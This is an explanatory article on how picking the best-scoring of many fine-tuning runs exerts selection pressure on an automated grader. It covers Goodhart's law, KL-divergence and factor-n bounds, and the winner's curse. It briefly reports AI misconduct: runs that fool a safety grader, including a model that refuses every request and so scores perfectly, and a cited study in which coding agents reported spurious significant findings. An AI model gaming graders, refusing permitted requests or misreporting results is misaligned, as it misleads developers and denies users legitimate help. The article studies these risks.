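# Picking the best of many fine-tuning runs as selection pressure on an automated grader

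## Fine-tuning sweeps, automated graders and why choosing a run is optimization

In fine-tuning, a developer takes a language model that has already learned to predict text and trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that it follows instructions, writes in a certain style or refuses dangerous requests. Developers usually train several versions, score each with an automatic test, and keep the one that scores highest. If the test mistakenly rewards some trait, the chosen version is more likely than the others to have it, even if the test played no part in training. How strong this effect becomes as developers train more versions is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one.

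### Runs, recipes and sweeps

A run is one complete fine-tuning of a model, determined by a recipe and a random seed. The recipe is everything the developer decides. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sorts those decisions into four groups: where the training data come from, how the developer processes them, the proportion of each subject in the mix, and the training settings, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the model's weights). The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, which determines whatever the developer leaves to chance, such as the order of the training examples. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports repeated runs of the published fine-tuning commands for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, with different seeds.

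During a run, the training software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, each of which is a working model that the developer could release. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, saved a checkpoint every 25 training steps and at the end of each run, producing 10, 11 or 31 per run depending on its length. In the median run, the best checkpoint beat the worst by 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. They point out that a developer with limited test data might not have been able to find the best checkpoint, even though the spread is visible afterwards.

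A sweep is a set of runs that a developer trains in order to choose among them. Developers accept the expense because nobody can reliably tell beforehand which recipe will work. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) swept two settings of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. On a model with 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations ended about 295 points apart on the Elo scale used in chess, which gives the best model's answer an 84.5% chance of beating the worst model's. The worst combinations left the model rated lower than before the training.

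Sweeps can be small. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists five learning rates, followed by one extra seed of the best. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on its successor, describes a sweep over learning rates in which the team used a suite of benchmarks to shortlist checkpoints. Human impressions entered only after that, when a set of "vibe-test" questions informed the final choice. The team kept a weighted average of two checkpoints from different learning rates. Any model considered in such a selection is a candidate, whether it comes from the end of a run or is a checkpoint from the middle. Automated research agents now also run sweeps, with far more candidates than a small team would try by hand.

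### Automated graders

Reading the output of hundreds of candidates would take people too long, so a program does the scoring. Three kinds of grader are common. A judge model is a language model that reads an answer and marks it against written instructions. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) reports that HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, averages the marks of two such judges on a five-point scale. A safety classifier, such as Llama Guard, is a narrower model trained to sort text into safe and unsafe. A benchmark is a fixed list of items with a scoring rule. In the simplest case the rule is an answer key, as with the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The kinds overlap. HarmBench is a benchmark of 400 harmful requests, but it takes a judge or a classifier to decide whether the model complied.

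True quality is what the developer wants from the model. The grader measures it imperfectly, and its error consists of measurement noise, which changes when the same grader scores the same candidate on new items, and grader bias, which stays the same.

A model's benchmark score can change when the same test is repeated. The Olmo 3 team scored 14 models three times each and found an average standard deviation of about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and about 0.2 points on the general-knowledge test MMLU. The repeats used the same questions, so these figures leave out the variation that new questions would add. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results, as cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026).

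Bias is worse, because adding items does not shrink it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apology at the start of an answer moved judges' preferences by up to 98%. A candidate that habitually apologizes would benefit on every item, old or new. *A Coin Flip for Safety* itself compares several safety judges with human labels and finds accuracy near chance when the attack, the topic or the model under test differs from what the judges had been validated on. The human labellers saw only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample leans towards hard cases. Rewriting the instructions may not help much either. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found that 13 judges mostly kept to their built-in idea of safety when the prompt defined it differently. The error also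 varies by subject. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges were better at spotting violence than at spotting bad financial advice.

A benchmark's choice of items can bias its results. Stewart and colleagues fitted statistical models to the HarmBench results of 81 language models and found that three separate tendencies to refuse predict the results much better than a single one. These cover plain requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. About a quarter of the items ask for copyrighted text. A candidate could therefore rank higher by refusing to recite song lyrics, without handling questions about nerve agents any differently.

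The scores still have some value. When Mahadik and colleagues had two unrelated judge models rank the same nine DPO configurations, the rankings correlated at 0.90 or above for every model size from 1.7 billion parameters up, though the correlation was slightly negative at 0.6 billion. The two rankings clearly reflected something in common, but some of it could be a shared bias, as Mahadik and colleagues acknowledge.

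### Why choosing a run is optimization

Gradient-based training calculates which direction to nudge each weight to improve some score, then nudges it. Grading the candidates and selecting one leaves their weights unchanged.

Selection changes which model reaches users. Suppose one candidate in five has a habit of apologizing. A developer who released a candidate at random would release one with the habit one time in five. If the grader gives apologies higher scores and the developer releases the top scorer, the odds go up, perhaps by a lot, even though nobody trained the habit in on purpose and no information from the grader reached any model's weights.

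In the sweep by Mahadik and colleagues, the choice of grader changed which candidate model came out best. For the 4-billion-parameter model, one learning rate scored highest on a set of fixed-answer benchmarks, but a learning rate one-fifth as large scored highest on a set of judge-scored chat benchmarks. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also warns that repeated evaluation and tuning can leave developers with models "implicitly optimised" for a benchmark, even with no benchmark item in the training data.

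Selection is more limited than gradient training because it can only return a model that one of the runs produced. Gradient training can produce, over thousands of small steps, a model that no sweep of feasible size would have found.

It helps to keep apart the ways in which a developer can use one and the same score:

- As a training signal, the score feeds back into the weights. In one experiment in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a method called evolution strategies used about 3,000 grades from a judge model for each training prompt.
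- As a pass mark, the score removes candidates below a line and is then ignored. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, threw out any model whose general ability had clearly fallen below the original's.
- As a ranking, the score puts the surviving candidates in order and the developer keeps the top one. Chen and colleagues did this with their safety scores.

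A pass mark puts no pressure on candidates to score above it. When candidates are ranked and the best is chosen, the pressure has no such limit, so adding candidates raises the winning score and selects for more of whatever produces high scores. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a developer who keeps training new runs until one passes is also searching, and a pass mark that almost no run reaches applies strong selection pressure.

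Developers also use the same grader for both training and selection. For *PragReST* (2026), the judge that supplied the training reward then ranked every saved checkpoint on fresh items. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes ranking checkpoints by the rewards they earned on the hardest recent training examples. This overlap makes the effect of selection hard to distinguish from the effect of training. The main case from here on is the cleaner one, in which the grader only ranks.

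### Goodhart's law

This risk is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, two of which, the regressional and the extremal, require only selection on an imperfect score.

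The regressional form is the simpler of the two. A score is true quality plus an error. A candidate with a very high score probably has high quality and probably also had a favourable error, because both raise the score. If all the candidates in a sweep were equally good, one would still come first, and its whole lead would be error. In a real sweep, the lead is a mixture of quality and error. The top score therefore tends to overstate the winner's true quality, which is known as the winner's curse. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that only a perfect measure avoids this. It is fairly benign, since the top scorer can still be the best bet even when its score is inflated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, since a developer who knows how large the errors usually are can lower the winning score accordingly.

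Another remedy is a held-out evaluation, a test that played no part in choosing the winner. How much it corrects depends on which parts of the test are new. New items scored by the same judge show how much of the winner's lead was measurement noise, but they don't remove the judge's bias. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* acknowledges that its final test used the same judge model that had supplied the training reward, and that earlier runs had already been tested on the same 200 prompts.

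In the extremal form, the relationship between score and quality holds over the ordinary range and fails at the far end. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A safety grader that only looks at harmful requests could fail in a similar way. Among typical fine-tuned models, those that refuse more of these requests may well be safer and better, but a model that refuses every request, harmful or not, gets a perfect score and is useless. A sweep of five runs probably wouldn't contain such a model, but a very large sweep over unusual recipes might, and the ranking would put it first. *Embedded Agency* notes that this failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply, with little warning in the ordinary range.

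The remaining two mechanisms require more than selection. Causal failures occur when someone intervenes on the score or on what drives it, and adversarial failures occur when an agent with other goals exploits the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) excluded adversarial failures on the grounds that its models were too weak for such strategies, and advised caution in extrapolating to stronger models.

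Whether hard selection is useless or harmful depends on the distribution of the grader's errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that what matters is the tail of the error distribution, that is, how often very large errors occur. They call it a weak law when further optimizing the measure does nothing for the goal, and a strong law when it sets the goal back.

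### KL divergence

The usual measure of how strongly a sweep selects is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here both distributions are over whole trained models, one for the models that the developer's recipes and seeds would produce and the other for the models that the developer would keep.

Take a recipe with only two outcomes. Depending on the seed, it yields a cautious model half the time and a lax one the other half. The developer trains two runs, and the grader always scores cautious above lax. Both runs come out lax one time in four, so the kept model is cautious three times in four. Selection has moved the odds from 50:50 to 75:25. For each outcome, KL divergence takes the new probability, multiplies it by the natural logarithm of the new probability over the old one, and adds up the results:

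0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.5) ≈ 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131

The shift is measured in nats, named after the natural logarithm, and is zero if the odds don't change. A developer who kept training until a cautious model appeared would move the odds from 50:50 to 100:0, a shift of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If only one seed in a hundred gave a cautious model, reaching the same certainty would be a larger shift of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Picking the best of n candidates can produce only a limited shift, because the maximum grows with the logarithm of n.

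KL divergence doesn't measure whether the shift was beneficial. A grader that always ranked the lax model first would have produced the same 0.131 nats.

### The running example

The calculations in later sections use an imaginary developer who wants an assistant that refuses harmful requests and stays helpful with everything else. A candidate's true quality is how well it does both. The grader is a single judge model that marks each candidate's answers to 400 items, the same number as in HarmBench.

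The developer trains 64 runs from the same starting model, varying the recipe and seed, and saves 8 checkpoints from each, which gives 512 candidates. The judge scores them all and the developer keeps the top one, which is best-of-n selection with n = 512. The winner becomes the starting model for the next round of 64 runs. After five rounds, the developer releases the last winner.

Eight checkpoints per run is slightly fewer than Chang and colleagues saved. Sixty-four runs is many more than the half-dozen in the OLMo 2 sweep, though an automated agent that trains small models could manage that many. The 512 candidates are less varied than 512 independent ones would be, because checkpoints from one run share most of their training, and runs with similar recipes may share their faults. The effective number of candidates is the number of fully independent ones that would produce the same selection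 pressure, and for this developer it is below 512.

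## Theory: how far picking the best of n runs can shift the outcome

Picking the top scorer of n runs can change the odds of what a developer releases by only a limited amount. The limit depends on n alone, regardless of the grader's quality. The standard proof assumes the runs are independent draws from one distribution, which is true if each run gets a fresh seed and a randomly chosen recipe.

### From scores to ranks

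Different graders use different scales, so the proof begins by replacing scores with ranks. The rank u of a run is the fraction of runs that score no higher than it does, in a very large population trained and scored in the same way. If no two runs tie, ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 however the scores are distributed, so a tenth of runs have a rank below 0.1 and half have a rank below 0.5.

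Now suppose the developer trains n runs and keeps the top one. The winner's rank is below u only if all n runs rank below u. Each does so with probability u, and the runs are independent, so the probability that they all do is uⁿ. With 64 runs, the chance that the winner comes from the lower 90% of the population is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. Differentiating uⁿ gives the probability density of the winner's rank:

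density = n·uⁿ⁻¹

A single random run has a density of 1 at every rank, so n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the factor by which selection multiplies the chance of getting a run of rank u. For 64 runs, the factor is 64 at the top, about 34 at the 99th percentile and 0.08 at the 90th.

Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, applied the same rule to whole trained models. They trained two text classifiers, logistic regression and a neural network, with 50 random settings each and calculated the expected best score for every sweep size up to 50. Logistic regression scored higher in sweeps of fewer than 10 runs, but the neural network scored higher in larger sweeps because its scores varied more. A large sweep can thus favour a recipe whose typical run is worse, as long as its best runs are better. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) had already noted that researchers usually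 don't report how many models they trained, even though that number affects how good the best one looks.

### The KL formula

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the multiplying factor, taken over the runs that the developer might keep:

KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ × ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du

The logarithm splits into ln n + (n−1)·ln u. The ln n part is a constant, so its average is ln n. The other part is n−1 times the average of ln u under the winner's density, which integration by parts gives as

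∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ × ln u du = [uⁿ·ln u]₀¹ − ∫₀¹ uⁿ⁻¹ du = −1/n

Adding the two parts gives

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n

Rank is the only property of a run that affects the factor, so the result holds for the distribution of trained models as well as the distribution of ranks.

| Candidates (n) | KL (nats) | Average rank of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 88.9% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
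| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 512 | 5.24 | 99.8% |
| 1000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

Except in the smallest sweeps, doubling the number of runs adds a little under ln 2 (about 0.69) nats. Doubling the 3.17 nats of a 64-run sweep would take about 1,550 runs.

The average rank in the last column is n/(n+1). This is also the chance that the winner outscores one more run trained afterwards, because each of the n+1 runs is equally likely to score highest.

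### Ties make the true shift smaller

For years, papers including *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* quoted the formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. For example, if a recipe is equally likely to yield a cautious or a lax model, choosing the better of two runs shifts the distribution of outcomes by 0.131 nats, while the formula gives 0.193.

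The gap between the formula and the true shift widens as n grows. The true shift cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, its value when picking a cautious model is certain, but the formula gives 3.17 nats for 64 runs and grows without limit.

The reason is that tied runs have no real order. They occupy an interval of ranks, and the formula gives runs at the top of the interval a higher chance of winning than those at the bottom, although all have the same chance. Beirami and colleagues replace the varying factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ with its average over the interval and show that this can only lower the KL divergence.

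They also show that if no single outcome has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots the true shift by at most 2n(n−1)δ, so it is nearly exact when ties are very unlikely. If the best possible outcome has probability ε, the true shift levels off at ln(1/ε) once n is well above 1/ε.

Beirami and colleagues assume that every outcome has its own score, which is unrealistic for runs because two models with different weights can easily get the same score. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, removes this assumption. The upper bound still holds with tied scores if the kept candidate is a typical member of the tied group. Equality holds if each candidate has its own score and the scores vary continuously.

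The number of distinct scores therefore affects the size of the shift. As Card and colleagues note, a test with finitely many items has finitely many possible accuracy scores. If the judge in the running example marks each of its 400 items pass or fail, there are 401 possible totals, and most runs will probably fall within a much narrower range. If runs were spread evenly over 20 totals, picking the best of 64 would shift the distribution by 2.83 nats instead of 3.17. With five equally common grades, the shift can't exceed ln 5 (1.61 nats). If a tenth of all runs get full marks, the limit is ln 10 (2.30 nats), however many runs the developer trains.

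A coarse grader thus reduces the selection pressure, but it also keeps the developer from telling which of the tied models are better. If the developer breaks ties with another score, the pressure rises again.

### Pass marks

A pass mark is the coarsest kind of grader because it has only two grades. Suppose a fraction w of runs would pass, and the developer keeps starting new runs until one passes. Beirami and colleagues show that the shift is exactly ln(1/w) and the search takes 1/w runs on average. If 80% of runs pass, the shift is only 0.22 nats.

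A strict pass mark can shift the outcome more than picking the best of a fixed number of runs. If one run in 64 passes, a developer who keeps training until a run passes needs 64 runs on average, and the shift is ln 64, or 4.16 nats. This is about one nat more than picking the best of 64, because the passing run always comes from the top 1/64 of the population. A fixed sweep of 64 runs has a 36% chance of containing no run from that top 1/64, in which case the developer keeps a lower-scoring one.

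Beirami and colleagues also show how to estimate the shift without knowing the pass rate. If the M-th run is the first to pass, the estimate is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1), which on average equals the KL divergence. A developer whose twentieth run was the first to pass would estimate 3.55 nats, though an estimate from a single search is very noisy.

The statistics paper *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) uses the same logarithm to bound how far an AI agent's choice of which analysis to report can distort the distribution of the data behind it. On simulated data with no real effects, four agents that were asked for a compelling finding reported statistically significant results between 54% and 98% of the time.

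### Rare properties of a run

For rare failures, a simpler argument gives a much stricter limit than KL divergence does. Let p be the chance that a single run has a given yes-or-no property, such as a flaw that tricks the grader into giving full marks. The kept run can have the property only if at least one of the n runs does, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the n separate chances, n × p. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of any such property by at most n. The density gives the same limit, since n·uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n.

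Suppose one run in a million fools the grader completely, so that the grader always ranks it first. If the developer keeps the top-ranked of 64 runs, the chance that it is such a run is still below 64 in a million. With 512 runs, the chance is below 512 in a million.

The KL divergence alone would not justify this confidence, because two procedures with the same divergence can carry very different risks of a rare failure. Another procedure that also shifted the distribution by 3.17 nats could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million property to about 27% by concentrating the whole shift on it.

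AI safety researchers have proposed building such a limit into agents on purpose. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents Jessica Taylor's design for a "quantilizer". A quantilizer picks an action at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution, rather than taking the highest-scoring action. This multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. A quantilizer with q = 1/64 has the same limit as a 64-run sweep.

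The limit applies to good properties too. If one run in 10,000 would be outstandingly safe, a 64-run sweep has at most a 0.64% chance of finding one.

The limit is not reassuring for common flaws. If one run in ten can fool the grader, a 64-run sweep contains at least one such run 99.9% of the time, and the developer keeps it. Even if only one run in 64 can, the chance is 64%. Selection is unlikely to pick a flawed run only if the flaw is much rarer than one in n, and developers will seldom know whether it is. A developer who examined all 64 runs and found no flaw could rule out only rates above about 4.6%, with 95% confidence. A second sweep of the same size could easily contain a flaw that common.

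The factor of n also covers only the effect of selection. If a developer changes the training data and this makes the flaw a thousand times more common, p rises before the grader scores any runs.

### Other measures of the shift

Mroueh derives similar bounds for several other measures of how far a distribution has moved. The proof first reduces best-of-n on any score to taking the largest of n exponentially distributed random numbers. It then uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem that applying the same operation to two distributions can't move them further apart. Each bound follows from an integral over n·uⁿ⁻¹.

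| Measure | Bound for best-of-n | At n = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | ln n − (n−1)/n | 3.17 |
| KL divergence with the two distributions swapped | n − 1 − ln n | 58.8 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.92 |
| Hellinger distance | 2(1−√n)²/(n+1) | 1.51 |
| Chi-squared | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 31.3 |
| Rényi divergence of order α | ln[n^α / (α(n−1)+1)] / (α−1) | tends to 4.16 as α grows |

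The Rényi divergence is a family of measures that give more weight to the largest changes as α increases. As α grows, the bound approaches ln n, the logarithm of the factor-n limit.

Total variation is the most that the probability of any property can change, so it is more useful for common properties. For n = 2 the bound is 0.25. The choice between a cautious and a lax run reaches this bound, since the probability of a cautious model rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

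The chi-squared bound limits the damage from grader errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the winner's error is at most √(1 + chi-squared) times the root-mean-square error over all runs (the square root of the average squared error). This multiplier is 5.7 for 64 runs and close to √(n/2) for large n.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of inequality for responses. It shows that the quality lost to grader error is at most on the order of the root-mean-square error times √n. It also constructs cases where the loss grows that fast and where the errors are concentrated in responses that a small sample would probably miss and a large one would probably include.

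The multiplier of 5.7 is a worst case, possible only if a few runs have enormous errors and the rest have almost none. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the winner's error averages at most 2.34 times the root-mean-square error. A developer who knows only the typical size of a grader's errors therefore can't tell how harmful a large sweep will be.

### How far the average score can move

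The figure of 2.34 comes from a calculation of how much selection raises the average score. Mroueh proves that if scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no procedure that shifts the distribution by a given KL divergence can raise the average score by more than

σ × √(2·KL)

The proof starts from a general inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan. For any positive number λ,

λ × (rise in average score) ≤ KL + ln(average of e^(λ × (score − mean)))

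The average on the right is over the population before selection. For a bell curve, its logarithm is λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ gives

rise in average score ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2

This inequality holds for every positive λ, and its right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2·KL)/σ. Substituting that value gives the bound. The bound also holds for distributions whose tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve, but σ then describes the tails.

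For best-of-n it is possible to check the bound against the exact answer, which is the expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve. Both are in standard deviations:

| Candidates (n) | Bound | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 1.55 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 2.52 | 2.34 |
| 512 | 3.24 | 3.04 |
| 1000 | 3.44 | 3.24 |

The bound is about 8% too high at n = 64. A procedure could reach it only by shifting the whole bell curve upwards without changing its shape, but picking the best of n also narrows the curve.

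The best score rises very slowly with n. Suppose the scores in a sweep have a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 64 runs will on average score 4.7 points above the mean, and the best of 512 will score 6.1 points above it. If more varied recipes raised the standard deviation to 3 points, the expected gain from 64 runs would be 7.0 points. Varying the recipes can therefore raise the best score more than adding runs. How much of the gain is real improvement depends on the grader's errors.

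The score can rise faster when its distribution has heavier tails. Mroueh's bound for one such family of distributions has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence itself, so the gain can grow like ln n instead of the square root of ln n. This could matter if a few unusual recipes produce extreme scores, although a percentage score can't go above 100.

The same reasoning applies to traits the developer never meant to select, such as the average length of a model's answers. If the trait follows a bell curve across runs, picking the best of 64 runs can raise it by at most 2.34 standard deviations on average. The increase reaches that limit only if the grader ranks the runs in order of that trait.

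### From responses to whole models

Beirami and colleagues, Mroueh, and Huang and colleagues all studied a setting in which a model answers the same prompt n times, a grader scores the answers, and the user sees the best one. The same proofs would work for anything else that one can draw at random and score, including a trained model.

Picking the best model applies much weaker selection than picking the best response to every prompt. If a developer uses one fixed model and picks the best of 64 answers to each of 400 prompts, each choice can shift the distribution by 3.17 nats. The choices are independent, so the total can reach about 1,270 nats. A developer who picks the best of 64 runs makes a single choice, which can shift the distribution by at most 3.17 nats. By the data-processing inequality, the distribution of the kept model's complete set of answers is also within 3.17 nats of the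 distribution for a randomly chosen run, however many prompts users send.

When picking among responses, a small KL divergence is also some reassurance about the model's other abilities. Beirami and colleagues suggest that their bound could help a compliance team guarantee that a system doesn't drift too far from a safe reference model. That guarantee doesn't carry over to picking among runs, because the reference there is a random run from the sweep, not the model the developer started from. With a single run there is no selection, so the KL divergence is zero even if fine-tuning removed every refusal the original model had.

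Conversely, if 64 runs behave almost identically but their scores differ in the third decimal place, picking the top one still counts as 3.17 nats, though users would never notice the difference. Much of such a small difference may be measurement noise. The bound still holds with a noisy grader, but the actual shift in the distribution of models is smaller, and it is zero if the scores are pure noise.

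Independence is the more problematic assumption. Runs that differ only in their seed satisfy it, and so does a random search, as Card and colleagues point out, because the developer draws each recipe separately from the same range. A grid doesn't, because the developer tries each recipe exactly once. If a grid has 64 recipes and the seed makes no difference, the same recipe wins every time the developer repeats the sweep. Its probability rises from 1/64 under a random pick from the grid to 1, a shift of ln 64, or 4.16 nats, which is more than the 3.17 nats that the formula allows.

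The factor-n limit still holds when the runs are not independent or use different recipes, because it only requires adding up their separate chances. For a grid, p becomes the average chance across the recipes. The kept model is then at most n times as likely to have any given property as a model picked at random from the sweep, so the KL divergence is at most ln n. This bound exceeds the formula's value by less than one nat.

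A cautious developer can therefore use ln n as the upper bound for any sweep planned in advance. In the first round of the running example, picking from 512 candidates can shift the outcome by at most 6.24 nats, or 5.24 if the candidates were independent draws. The true shift is probably even smaller because checkpoints from the same run are so similar.

Neither figure is reliable for an adaptive search, in which the developer or a program looks at earlier scores before choosing the next recipe. The grader then influences which runs exist, and comparing the winner with a random run from the same search does not measure that influence. The same problem arises when each round starts from the previous round's winner.

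## Theory: how much of the winning score is real improvement

If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 64 runs beats the average run by about 2.34 standard deviations. Part of that lead is true quality and part is the grader's error. If these two parts vary independently and both follow bell curves, a fixed share of the lead is real, however many runs the developer trains. When those assumptions fail, the real share can fall to zero or become negative.

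### Splitting a score into three parts

A run's score is the sum of four terms:

score = average score + true quality + grader bias + measurement noise

The last three terms are deviations from the average run, so each is zero on average. Only bias that differs between runs affects which run wins. A judge that gives every run 10 points too many raises the average score but doesn't change the winner.

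Let q, b and e be the standard deviations of true quality, grader bias and measurement noise. The variances of independent quantities add, so the standard deviation of the score is s = √(q² + b² + e²). Let m be the expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner's expected score is then m × s above average.

To find how much of this is quality, consider all the runs with one particular score. With independent bell curves, the average quality of such runs rises in a straight line with their score. The slope is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. The covariance is simply q², because quality is unrelated to either kind of error. A run that scores x points above average therefore has an expected true quality of (q²/s²) × x above average. The grader ranks runs on score alone, so this also holds for the winner,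 whose x averages m × s. The same reasoning applies to the other two parts:

- expected gain in true quality = m × q²/s
- expected gain in grader bias = m × b²/s
- expected gain in measurement noise = m × e²/s

Suppose that the standard deviations are 2 points for quality, 2 for bias and 1 for noise. These values are only illustrative, since real runs may differ by more or less. The standard deviation of the score is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3 points, and the winner's expected lead over the average run is as follows, in points:

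| Runs (n) | m | Score | True quality | Grader bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 7.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 512 | 3.04 | 9.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 1000 | 3.24 | 9.7 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 1.1 |

With 64 runs, the winner scores 7.0 points above average but is actually only 3.1 points better. Choosing it is still worthwhile, because it is better than the average run about 97% of the time, and a perfect grader would have found a run only 4.7 points better than average.

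All three parts are multiples of m, so they grow at the same slow rate, roughly as √(ln n). The usual approximation for m is √(2 ln n), but *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) warns that it holds only for large n. For four candidates, the approximation gives 1.67, but the correct value is 1.03. Training 512 runs instead of 64 raises each part by about 30%, so the share of the lead that is real improvement stays at q²/s², or 44%. The larger sweep therefore yields a better model on average, but it inflates the winning score by 5.1 points instead of 3.9.

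### What re-scoring removes

Retesting the winner with the same judge on 400 new items removes the noise from its lead but not the bias, so the expected lead falls from 7.0 points to 6.2. Half of the remaining lead is bias, but a developer who saw the lead shrink by only 11% might conclude that almost all of it was real.

Re-scoring every run and correlating the old scores with the new ones is misleading in the same way. The expected correlation, (q² + b²)/s² = 0.89, measures how repeatable the scores are and is twice the real share.

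A longer test doesn't help much either. With unlimited items the noise would disappear, and the true gain from 64 runs would rise from 3.1 points to 3.3. The bias in the winner's lead would also rise to 3.3, because without noise the judge's bias would have more influence on which run wins. Halving the standard deviation of the bias would help more, raising the true gain to 3.8 points and reducing the bias in the winner's lead to 1.0.

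Noise is easy to estimate. Hu and Tang calculate it from how often runs get different marks on the same item. For pass-or-fail marks, the variance of the noise is about d/(2k), where k is the number of items and d is the fraction of items on which two typical runs get different marks. If two typical runs get different marks on 8% of the items in a 400-item test, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point.

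### Older versions of the same result

Animal breeders use the same arithmetic to predict how much a trait will improve in the next generation. In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is how far the selected parents exceed the herd's average, R is how far their offspring exceed it, and h², the heritability, is the share of the variation that offspring inherit. In the 64-run example, S is 7.0 points, h² is 4/9 and R is 3.1 points. Hu and Tang trace the equation to work by Lush in 1937 and apply it to systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps the best-scoring version. The same algebra applies to fine-tuning runs.

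Their model also includes the average quality of the candidates, which matters because a developer can always keep the starting model. If fine-tuning made the average run 4 points worse than the starting model, the winner of 64 runs would score 3.0 points higher than the starting model but actually be 0.9 points worse. Hu and Tang show that switching is worthwhile only if the winner's lead exceeds the average run's deficit multiplied by the ratio of error variance to quality variance. Here that threshold is 4 × 5/4, or 5 points, if the starting model's own score is accurate.

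Decision analysts call the overstatement the optimizer's curse, the name used in Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The paper considers someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. When all the options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten (Smith and Winkler's calculations, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, 2019). The shortfall is smaller when the options differ in value. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler first reported a shortfall of 0.22, then corrected it to 0.54 in 2007 after a reader noticed an error in the simulation.

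Ben-Haim gives a short proof that the curse holds for errors with any distribution, even if they are correlated with one another. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's and a true value no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. If every estimate is right on average, the best option's overestimate averages zero, so the chosen option's averages at least zero.

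Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the example, this means multiplying the winner's lead of 7.0 by 4/9, which gives the correct 3.1. If some recipes have noisier scores than others, shrinking can also change which run ranks first. Ben-Haim objects that the decision-maker has to get the necessary probabilities from somewhere. A developer can calculate s from the scores but can't separate q from b without some other measure of quality.

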